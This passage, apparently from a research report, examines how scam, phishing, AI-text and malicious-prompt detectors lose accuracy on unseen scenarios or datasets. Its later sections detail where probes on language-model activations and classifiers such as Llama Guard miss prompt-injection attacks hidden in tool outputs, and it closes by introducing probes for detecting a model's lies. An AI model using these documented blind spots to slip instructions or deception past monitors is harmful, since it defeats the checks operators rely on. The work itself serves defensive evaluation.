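The best possible threshold was therefore barely better than flagging every submission. When the task was limited to submissions that the assistant had retrieved (99.88% of them in Phase 2), the detector's AUC was 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. Almost nothing the detector learned about this task in one phase seems to have transferred to the next.

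F1 also depends on how common the positives are. For predicting whether the assistant would call a tool, F1 fell from 0.527 on the random split to 0.077 across phases, but tool calls had also become rarer, from 11.11% of submissions to 6.31%. That change alone lowers the F1 of always answering "yes" from 0.200 to 0.119.

The detector was a linear classifier over words and word pairs, far simpler than a current language model, so the size of these drops may not carry over to stronger systems. The participants were also adapting their submissions to the assistant, so the gap in the phase split reflects both a change of period and adversarial pressure, and the two effects can't be separated.

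## How far do scam and AI-text detectors fall on new scenarios?

The imaginary scam filter has a close counterpart in South Korea. In *Towards Reliable and Practical Phishing Detection*, Cho and Seo (2025) trained small language models to recognise fraudulent texts and phone calls, then repeated the training with one type of scam left out. The Korea Internet & Security Agency and the national police helped them collect 449,118 reports from the public between August 2022 and June 2023. After removing duplicates and harmless messages, they had 94,602 scams.

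They sorted the scams by who the scammer pretends to be. In four types, the scammer sends a text posing as a lender offering a cheap loan, a courier reporting a delivery problem, a payment service confirming a purchase the victim never made, or a relative who urgently needs money. In the other two, the scammer calls, posing as an official or a lender, and a speech-recognition model transcribes the call. Each type counts as a scenario here, though a broad one.

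Cho and Seo also included messages that resemble the scams among their 205,870 genuine examples. Paid contributors supplied real messages on the same themes, such as lawful loan offers. For the relative type, a fifth of 100,000 everyday messages contained words common in the scams, such as those for "mum", "phone" and "repair", so looking for those words alone would help a model less.

The test has 253 texts, 119 scams and 134 genuine, which Cho and Seo picked by hand because people struggle to tell them apart. Fifty ordinary participants classified 52% of them correctly, and five trained evaluators classified 75.1% correctly. The test of calls has 730 transcripts. Both tests stay the same while the training data change, so a fall in accuracy can't come from harder test messages. Torralba and Efros's comparison of image collections had not ruled out that explanation.

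### Leaving out one type of scam

The table shows accuracy for KoBERT, a Korean language model small enough to run on a user's device. Standard training adjusts all of the model's weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a small number of added weights. In the third method, Cho and Seo also continued the model's general language training on phishing text.

| Test | Training method | All types in training | Tested type left out | Held-out gap |
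|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Standard | 68.75% | 37.39% | 31.4 points |
| Texts | LoRA | 71.07% | 60.23% | 10.8 points |
| Texts | LoRA + phishing text | 77.48% | 65.38% | 12.1 points |
| Calls | Standard | 94.23% | 71.52% | 22.7 points |
| Calls | LoRA | 74.95% | 70.75% | 4.2 points |
| Calls | LoRA + phishing text | 83.08% | 77.93% | 5.2 points |

With standard training, accuracy on unseen types of text was 60% for parcel scams but 27.5% to 30% for the other three. On each of those three, always answering "scam" or always answering "genuine" would have scored more than 43%, so the model must have been relying on features that led it to the wrong answer. The choice of test messages probably contributed, since they included scams that look genuine and genuine messages that look like scams, and superficial cues mislead on both. The 37% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance on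 everyday traffic, where most messages are easier.

LoRA's advantage over standard training was 2.3 points on known types of text, small enough for a developer to ignore, but 22.8 points on unseen types. Cho and Seo attribute the benefit to LoRA preserving general knowledge that full retraining can overwrite.

On calls, however, LoRA's gap was smaller because it was 19 points worse than standard training on known types of call. It was no better on unseen types. A tester who reported only the gap would wrongly recommend LoRA for calls.

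The third method has the best overall accuracy on unseen types, for both texts and calls. However, Cho and Seo describe the additional text only as phishing data. If it included messages of the held-out type, that type was not entirely new to the model. The results for single types are also imprecise because each type has only 31 to 80 test texts. At an accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±11 to ±17 points.

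For calls, the average combines two very different results. After standard training on fake lenders, KoBERT classified 88.42% of calls correctly in the fake-official test, but after training on fake officials, it managed only 54.72% in the fake-lender test. The choice of genuine calls may explain some of this gap. Cho and Seo couldn't obtain recordings of real government calls, so they used customer-service calls, casual conversations and calls from pollsters. A model can learn to tell a stern official from small talk without learning what separates a fraudulent loan offer from a lawful one.

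### Phishing email from an unfamiliar corpus

Email researchers usually hold out a corpus, which is a source rather than a scenario. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan did this with two linear classifiers based on word frequencies. When they trained on one corpus and tested on another, F1 varied widely with the pairing. Training on five corpora and testing on the sixth gave steadier results, with an F1 of 0.820 to 0.899 for logistic regression and 0.761 to 0.891 for a linear support vector classifier.

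Variety in the training data helped, but the same two kinds of classifier could still identify which corpus an email came from, with 97.2% and 98.1% accuracy. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan inspected the most influential features, masked some of them, and found that the phishing detectors relied partly on corpus markers, dates, headers and fragments of web addresses.

The researchers also varied the proportion of phishing in the mail. Detectors trained on phishing-heavy data kept high recall at a fixed threshold, but their recall fell sharply once the researchers capped the number of alerts. Detectors trained where phishing was rare flagged too few phishing messages when phishing was common. Some of the variation in F1 between corpora may therefore come from their different proportions of phishing.

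*AURA* (2026) reports a much smaller drop of about four points for an email detector, from an F1 of 0.986 in distribution to 0.950 and 0.944 on two unseen collections. On the first of these collections, F1 ranges from 0.979 for phishing sent in 2017 to 0.925 for phishing sent in 2025. The paper links the decline to more convincing web domains and to messages written with the help of language models.

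That collection combines phishing from 2015 to 2025 with genuine mail from Enron, a company that collapsed in 2001. The phishing and genuine mail come from different sources, so this test can't establish that the gap is small.

### Looking for the fraud instead of the story

If a detector fails because it has learned the story around a fraud, one remedy is to base its decisions on something other than the story. In *Detecting Continuously Evolving Scam Calls under Limited Annotation*, Ma, Su and colleagues studied scam calls on recruitment, ride-hailing and delivery platforms. They argue that the usual detectors become less effective because they are designed for a fixed set of scam narratives. They instead use expert knowledge to write rules describing scam and normal calls, and prompt a large language model to apply them.

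The detector in *Targeting the Needle, Ignoring the Haystack* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) first checks the transcript for a predefined list of signals, then uses a logical rule to combine them into a verdict. For the parcel scam, the signals might be a request for card details and a sender who cannot show any link to the courier. Wu and colleagues report that the detector is more robust than traditional baselines, particularly when the service context changes.

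This design blocks some shortcuts, because a rule that receives only the list of signals can't use an odd sum or clumsy grammar. But a learned model still finds the signals, and it may recognise "a request for card details" by the phrases that usually surround one. Errors also accumulate. If a verdict needs three signals, and the detector finds each one 90% of the time in a new context, independently of the others, it catches only 73% of the scams. The list also comes from frauds that experts already know, so a proper test would have to hold out a tactic as well as a setting.

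### Detectors of machine-written text

Detection rates can also depend on which language model wrote the message. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of phishing written by language models, includes an experiment that changes only that model. Detection rates changed significantly for every detector, but the same model could make detection harder for one detector and easier for another.

Schools, publishers and conference organisers want to know whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined detectors for this by training RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with 125 or 355 million parameters depending on the version, on four benchmarks in turn. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains student theses and paper abstracts, and MAGE and MIRAGE mix several kinds of text. MAGE is the largest training source, with 437,000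 examples from ten domains and 27 generators.

On in-distribution test data, this plain detector roughly matched or beat the specialised ones. Its AUC on the four benchmarks ranged from 0.976 to 1.000. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught all the peer reviews written by GPT-4o, while the detector released with the peer-review benchmark caught 63.5%.

Shen and colleagues then trained the larger RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's domains and tested it on the tenth, using the same generators in training and testing. The right-hand column gives the share of machine-written texts the model caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

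| Held-out domain | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit debates | 0.987 | 86.6% |
| Scientific writing | 0.953 | 72.0% |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.975 | 69.2% |
| Simple explanations | 0.957 | 66.2% |
| Short news items | 0.933 | 62.6% |
| Everyday scenes to complete | 0.930 | 60.2% |
| Stories from writing prompts | 0.971 | 55.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 50.8% |
| Five-sentence stories | 0.865 | 37.4% |
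| BBC news | 0.825 | 27.4% |
| Average | 0.934 | 58.8% |

On MAGE's ordinary test set, the detector had an AUC of 0.982 and caught 80.1% of AI-written texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, holding out a domain lowered AUC by 0.048 but detection by 21 percentage points. Reddit debates were an exception, with both figures slightly above the in-distribution ones. The figures for individual domains are imprecise because each domain contributes at most 500 human-written texts to the test. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore allows at most five false alarms, so a handful of odd texts can move the threshold a lot.

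FAID has test sets that change the topic, the generator or both, so their effects can be compared. RoBERTa, classifying text as human, machine or a mixture of the two, lost far more accuracy on a new kind of writing than on new generators. It scored 93.7% on familiar topics and generators, and 92.7% on the same topics with three new generators. On English-language exam essays, which were a new kind of text, it scored 72.7% with the familiar generators and 67.7% with the new ones.

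### How a good AUC can hide a useless detector

Changing the whole benchmark produced stranger results. Each row below is a detector trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAID | Peer reviews | 0.949 | 83.2% |
| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |
| Peer reviews | FAID | 0.785 | 34.0% |
| MAGE | FAID | 0.718 | 3.8% |
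| Peer reviews | MAGE | 0.533 | 3.4% |

On FAID, the detector trained on MIRAGE catches almost no AI text despite a respectable AUC. The one trained on peer reviews catches eight times as much, even though its AUC is much lower.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a share ε of the human-written texts score higher than every machine-written text, and all the other human-written texts score lower than every machine-written one. A random pair is then in the wrong order only when the human text belongs to the first group, so

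$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \varepsilon$$

Suppose a share ε of human texts score above every machine text, and the rest score below every machine text. To hold false positives at 1%, the tester must set the threshold above the scores of 99% of human texts. If ε is more than 1%, that threshold is also above the score of every machine text, so the detector catches none. With ε at 8%, the detection rate is zero even though the AUC is 0.92. The AUC stays high because it also counts comparisons with the other 92% of human texts, which all score below the machine texts.

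The detection rates in both tables are also kinder than real use would be, because the tester sets the threshold on human texts from the new domain itself. A deployed detector keeps its old threshold, and then the whole distribution of scores can move without any change in AUC. Let *h* be the score of a human text and *m* the score of a machine text, and suppose that in a new domain both rise by the same amount *s*. Every pair stays in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold *t* becomes

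$$\text{FPR}(s) = P(h + s > t)$$

If human scores follow a normal distribution and *t* originally gave 1% false positives, a shift of one standard deviation raises the rate to about 9%, and a shift of two raises it to about 37%.

Shen and colleagues found a severe version of this in the ten held-out domains. Of 5,000 human-written texts, 3,019 (60.4%) scored at least 0.95, so the detector rated them almost certainly machine-written. The machine texts also scored near 1, but many scored slightly higher than the human texts, which is enough for a high AUC. Over 99% of all scores were within 0.05 of one end of the scale, and only 69% of those confident classifications were correct. Nearly all the errors were human texts labelled as machine-written.

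If a school used the detector to flag every essay scoring above 0.95, a false positive rate of 60.4% means it would wrongly flag about 544 of the 900 human-written essays in a batch of 1,000. The errors are probably one-sided because the detector learned what human writing looks like in nine domains and treats other human writing as machine-written.

Formal guarantees on false positives don't remove the problem. *CyberCane* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, points out that the usual guarantees assume the held-out and deployment data are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same distribution. One method relaxes this assumption but needs an estimate of how the two distributions differ. The shift is also hard to notice without labels from the new setting.

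### More examples or more scenarios

MIRAGE's training set has only 1,000 texts, 500 written by people and 500 polished by GPT-3.5, but a detector trained on it transferred better than one trained on MAGE's far larger set. Both detectors used the larger RoBERTa. The MIRAGE detector had an AUC of 0.995 on peer reviews, against 0.931 for the MAGE detector, and 0.920 on FAID, against 0.718. The two benchmarks differ in almost everything else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but a large training set did not ensure transfer.

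Shen and colleagues also trained on three pooled benchmarks and tested on the fourth, after removing any training text that shared a run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) with a test text. The table gives AUC. The single-source column shows the range across the three detectors each trained on one of the other benchmarks.

| Held-out benchmark | In distribution | Single source | Pooled, smaller RoBERTa | Pooled, larger RoBERTa |
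|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000 | 0.931–0.995 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.533–0.605 | 0.565 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.718–0.920 | 0.779 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.752–0.828 | 0.827 | 0.868 |

With the larger model, pooling beat the best single source on three of the four benchmarks, although on two of them the margin was tiny. Pooling is also the safer choice in advance, because a developer can't know which single source is best without the test results. But it came close to the in-distribution score only on peer reviews. On MAGE, the pooled detectors scored below the 0.725 AUC of a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text. Shen and colleagues attribute that detector's advantage to the text from GPT-2's era in MAGE, so one source that happened to resemble the target helped more than three additional sources.

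Training on data from the new setting helped most. On FAID's exam essays, some additional training on a separate set of such essays raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%. On MAGE's held-out domains, Shen and colleagues adapted a detector using ten labelled texts per class from the new domain and a training method that simulates this adaptation on each of the nine known domains. Combining the adapted detector with the original raised average detection at 1% false positives from 58.8% to 69.0%, recovering about half of what the detector had lost. In a related test on another benchmark, training on 50 texts per class instead of five made almost no difference.

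Adding new scenarios to the training data can reduce a detector's performance on the old ones. Cho and Seo also trained a separate KoBERT on each type of text scam. These models averaged 78.78%, each tested on its own type, compared with 68.75% for the standard KoBERT trained on all four types. A small model may not have enough capacity to learn all four well.

The added examples don't have to be scams either. When Cho and Seo replaced general conversations with genuine messages on the same themes as the scams, a smaller Korean model's accuracy on the hard texts rose from 56.79% to 71.56%. For the parcel-fee filter, a few hundred real notices from couriers missing from its training data might help more than another 10,000 copies of the scam. After adding those notices, the developers would need messages from still other couriers to test whether the filter has improved.

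## Does the gap differ between model families?

Cho and Seo worked mainly with KoBERT, and Shen and colleagues with RoBERTa, so neither study shows how much the held-out gap depends on the language model. Fomin varied the model and kept the data the same in the tests of malicious-prompt probes described earlier. The data consist of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets (17 after merging two). The activations came from four language models in three families. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

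| Language model | Random split (AUC) | Leave-one-dataset-out (AUC) | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.153 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.169 |

(Fomin gives the last gap as 16.5 points, but the two AUCs differ by 16.9.)

The four models' scores differ by at most 0.003 on random splits, but by up to 0.091 on unseen datasets. Suppose a developer can't afford to run a 27-billion-parameter model beside the product and has to choose among the other three. They would choose Qwen-3.5-2B based on random splits, since it is the cheapest and scores slightly higher than Llama. On a new dataset, the Qwen probe would put about 171 of every 1,000 malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with 88 for the Llama probe.

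### Family, size or something else

The two Qwen models are also the smallest of the four, so the table can't show whether Qwen models make worse detectors or smaller models do. Fomin also ran the held-out test on Llama-3.3-70B, without the matching random split, and got an AUC of 0.910, almost the same as for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Size made little difference within that family, at least above 8 billion parameters. A Qwen model of about 8 billion parameters would be a better test of the family explanation.

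Reporting three decimal places also overstates how certain the differences are. Fomin reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for Llama-3.1-8B, but this is far too narrow because it treats the prompts as independent when they come in only 17 clusters. The 0.008 difference between Gemma and Llama therefore means very little. The Qwen models' deficit is about ten times that size and more likely to be real, but confirming it would require a cluster bootstrap over datasets.

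The top two models swap places when ranked by accuracy instead of AUC. Gemma has the higher held-out AUC, but its probe classified only 68.3% of held-out prompts correctly from raw activations, compared with 81.8% for Llama. The fixed threshold of 0.5 is probably the reason. For Llama alone, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some held-out datasets to 0.73 on another, so 0.5 fails badly on some datasets but not others.

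Results on single datasets vary far more. InjecAgent consists of attacks hidden in the output of tools that an AI agent has called. When Fomin held it out, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks using Llama-3.1-8B and none using Qwen-3.5-2B. Results also varied within the Llama family and with the layer the probe read. Using the larger Llama, the probe caught 28.7% when it read the activations at layer 50 and 64.8% when it read them at the last layer. InjecAgent also has no harmless examples, so a score of 0% shows only that every attack fell below the threshold. The Qwen probe might still rank those attacks above harmless tool outputs.

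For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin could compare familiar and unfamiliar data separately on six datasets that have official test sets. The two conditions don't use exactly the same prompts, because the held-out test uses a capped sample.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
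| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Every Enron email is harmless, so any email the probe flags there is a false positive. The false positive rate on this ordinary office email rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The probe's performance barely dropped on SafeGuard, so reporting only the average gap hides both results.

### Do the probes recognise the dataset?

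Fomin's dataset classifier was 96.6% accurate using *sparse autoencoder features*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text, in the hope that each will correspond to one recognisable concept. The list for Llama has 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a time. The classifier was still 89.1% accurate using the raw activations that Fomin's main probe takes as input, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A probe could therefore use the identity of the dataset, though these results don't show that it does.

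Fomin therefore looked for features whose usefulness depends on one dataset. A linear probe gives each feature *j* a weight. Let $w_j$ be its weight after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset *i*. The *coefficient retention* of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, stays close to 2.0 in most retrained probes, but drops to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.03. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse.

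Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights in each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%), the two models with suitable autoencoders. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 flagged features were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so an analyst might have distrusted them anyway. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts and would have looked like real evidence, but one of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset.

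Fomin cautions that the flagged features are not shown to cause the held-out gap. Removing all 14 lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much the same information. The model comparison doesn't support a causal link either, since Gemma had more flagged features than Llama but a slightly smaller gap.

Retention can also be wrong in both directions. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, the features that genuinely detect it will lose their weight when that dataset is removed, so they will look like shortcuts. A shortcut that two datasets share can pass as genuine because it will survive the removal of either one. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful material, and their activations in the model are unusually similar. The probe was right on 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin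 held out one dataset at a time, but on only 44.6% when he held out the whole category.

### Removing what identifies the dataset

If a probe leans on the dataset's identity, one might hope to delete that information and force the probe to use something else. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *U*, the cleaned version of an activation *h* is

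$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

A probe trained on the cleaned activations was 1.75 percentage points less accurate on unseen datasets, on average. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions removed in cleaning. Some datasets changed far more than the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of email attacks, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

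The probable explanation is that some of the same information identifies both the dataset and the attack. An instruction buried in a tool's output is a good sign that a prompt comes from InjecAgent, and it is also what makes the prompt an attack. The probe's weights fit this explanation. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so any 16 random directions should contain about 0.4% of the probe's weight, but the 16 that identify the dataset contained 9.2%. Fomin treats this as evidence that the two signals overlap, not as proof that one depends causally on the other.

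Deleting those directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. The table shows how each changed accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delete the features with low retention (Gemma only) | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
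| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give every dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Delete the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None of them comes close to recovering the 17 to 25 points lost on datasets such as Qualifire and Jayavibhav. Fomin did not search settings exhaustively, particularly for adversarial training, whose results varied from run to run.

Part of this failure was predictable from the data. Adversarial training is meant to make the datasets indistinguishable inside the model. But in 11 of the 17 datasets every prompt has the same label, so among those 11, whatever separates malicious prompts from harmless ones also separates the datasets. A method that fully hid the dataset would hide the label too. Reweighting changes how much each known dataset counts but adds no new kind of prompt.

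The result agrees with an earlier comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), in which specialised methods did no better than careful ordinary training. A developer should therefore not choose a model because its training method is advertised as robust, unless that method has beaten well-tuned ordinary training on held-out data.

### Changing the probe instead of the model

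David and colleagues extended the held-out test to 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. They compared five probe designs on one language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest reads the activation at the last token of the user's message, and another averages the activations of the last 16 tokens. The other three read the whole message. One takes a plain average across the tokens, one uses attention to learn how much weight to give each token, and one picks out the strongest signals.

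AUC was 0.998 and accuracy was above 99% on random splits. The table shows the results on held-out datasets. The AUC columns cover only the seven datasets with enough examples of both labels to compute it, while accuracy covers all 29.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Pooled AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Whole message, plain average | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
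| Whole message, attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Whole message, strongest signals | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

A different method scores best in each column. The attention probe has the best mean AUC, which compares prompts only within a dataset, but comes third when the scores are pooled. This is the pooling problem described earlier, and it may also explain some of the gap in Fomin's pooled figures.

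On a single language model, mean AUC differs by about 0.1 between the best and worst probe. This is roughly the difference between the best and worst language model in Fomin's test, though the comparison is loose because the collections and averages differ. Still, changing only the probe could change a ranking of model families. Training also matters. In Cho and Seo's phishing tests, training the same model in a different way cut the gap on texts from 31 points to 11.

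Results on InjecAgent again varied widely between probes. The last-token probe caught all of its attacks, while the strongest-signals probe, which had the best overall accuracy, caught 6.6%. All five probes flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations in APIGen-MT, where an assistant uses tools over several turns. On xLAM, another harmless tool-use dataset, the last-token probe flagged 92.7% of examples and the attention probe flagged 0.5%. In a product that calls tools, the last-token probe could block almost all normal traffic, and a test on random splits would not have revealed this.

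At a false positive rate of 1%, the last-token probe caught 97.4% of attacks on random splits but an average of 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets. The held-out average uses a threshold reset for each dataset, which a deployed probe wouldn't have.

One change that did help was adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and training the probe to read the activation at the end of that text. David and colleagues designed this to protect the probe from typing errors, but it also raised held-out accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%. Detection at 1% false positives rose from 38.9% to 47.2%, so the probe still misses more than half of the attacks at that rate. The gain in accuracy is larger than any in Fomin's table of remedies, though it was measured on a different collection of datasets.

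Ready-made detectors don't easily solve the problem. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe, tested on held-out datasets, with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe conversations, at the same false positive rate of 3.0%. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, while the probe caught 63.9%. For instructions hidden in material that the model was processing, the probe caught 60.4% and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught 8% of the hidden instructions, while Deepset's caught more than 99.9% of the hidden instructions but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

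### Does the best model on familiar data stay the best?

A developer may be able to tolerate inflated scores if they still rank the candidate models correctly. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Benchmarks may have helped because they ranked models correctly even when they exaggerated every model's ability.

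The strongest evidence for stable rankings comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognise images, and measured each one's accuracy on familiar data and on data from a different distribution. After a standard transformation of the two accuracies, the models fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{known}}) + b$$

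Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly gathered version. It accounted for 98.4% among models tested on satellite photographs from later years, with each model judged on its worst region.

Model family hardly mattered on most of these tests. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a network's size, settings, training length or amount of training data from the same distribution moved it along the line but not off it. One exception was wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

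When models follow a line like this, a larger held-out gap does not by itself show that a model is less robust. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, values chosen only for illustration, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would have 87.4% on new data, a gap of 7.6 points. A model with 90% would have 78.3%, a gap of 11.7 points. The second model's gap would be larger only because its starting accuracy is lower. To show that one family is more robust than another, a tester has to show that its models lie above the line that the others follow.

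Where such a line holds, it makes sense to choose the model with the highest in-distribution score and expect that score to drop. But Miller and colleagues also found cases where the line broke down. On slides of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Fomin's four models look more like the tissue-slide case. Their in-distribution AUCs are all so close to 1 that there is almost no difference to rank them by.

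The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can make models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse outside the training distribution. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's out-of-distribution error under such conditions. Shortcuts can cause the same reversal when models rely on them instead of more complicated evidence. Models A and B from the start of this report are a small example.

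### A held-out test that leaves the cue in place

The line itself may reflect how researchers built the tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks change the data without breaking the cues that models use as shortcuts. A model that relies on these cues keeps its advantage, so the benchmark can't reveal its weakness. They derived conditions under which a test exposes this weakness and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed the line.

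Suppose the team building the scam filter holds out ten schemes, and in eight of them scammers still send shortened links and demand small odd sums. Model B is right 95% of the time on those eight and 50% of the time on the other two, for an average of 86%. Model A is right 80% of the time, as usual. The team would still choose Model B, which relies on the cue, even after holding out whole scenarios as it should.

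Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. If eight in ten future schemes will contain the cue, Model B will catch more scams, and the benchmark result is correct. The criticism applies when someone uses the same result to claim that shortcuts are harmless, or when the schemes where the cue fails matter most. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for tests in which a real event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual associations. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

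In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard held-out sets for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained over half of the held-out set. In the scam example, these groups would be like the two schemes without the cue. A search like this will find some such examples by chance in any large test set, so it matters that the groups were semantically coherent. Someone choosing a model should compare the candidates scheme by scheme before looking at the average.

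### One held-out test may not predict another

A model that does well on a properly chosen held-out dataset may still do badly on the next one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied two model families, OPT and OLMo2, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others. The table shows accuracy for the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset, with the spread over three runs. Guessing would give 50%.

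| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 84.1 ± 5.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 ± 2.3 | 60.7 ± 5.8 |
| RTE | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
| HANS | 58.8 ± 5.6 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 65.4 ± 2.6 |
| WNLI | 52.0 ± 1.4 | 73.9 ± 1.0 |
| PAWS | 49.7 ± 4.1 | 69.6 ± 0.9 |

Which model family appears to generalise better depends on the test dataset. OPT appears better by 16 points on SciTail, OLMo2 appears better by 20 points on PAWS, and the two appear about equal on RTE.

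Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that improves on one outside test tends to improve on another, beyond what its in-distribution score would predict. They measured performance at several checkpoints *t* during training. For each outside test *d*, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the outside score from the in-distribution score, and kept the leftover part:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{in}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

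A positive correlation (ρ) means that unexpectedly good results on one test tend to go with unexpectedly good results on the other. The same pair of tests could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, with no clear pattern by family, size or training data. If robustness were a single quality that a model has more or less of, most of these correlations would be positive.

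These experiments cover one task, with small training sets and no model above 32 billion parameters, and each correlation comes from only three training runs. Larger models might behave more consistently. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the pretraining data included some of the test data. Even so, the table shows that choosing between families on one held-out dataset is risky. A developer deciding between Llama and Qwen for a scam filter would do better to train the complete detector on each, with the probe and threshold they intend to use. They could then test both on several held-out schemes, including at least one without the familiar cues, and on a set of unfamiliar but genuine messages.

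## Do lie detectors and safety training hold up in new scenarios?

Researchers also train probes to detect a language model's lies, meaning statements that contradict what the model takes to be true. Here, a new scenario is a new kind of lie or a new reason for lying. Models rarely lie unprompted, so researchers usually collect examples by telling a model to be dishonest. The training data then contain the instruction as well as the lie.

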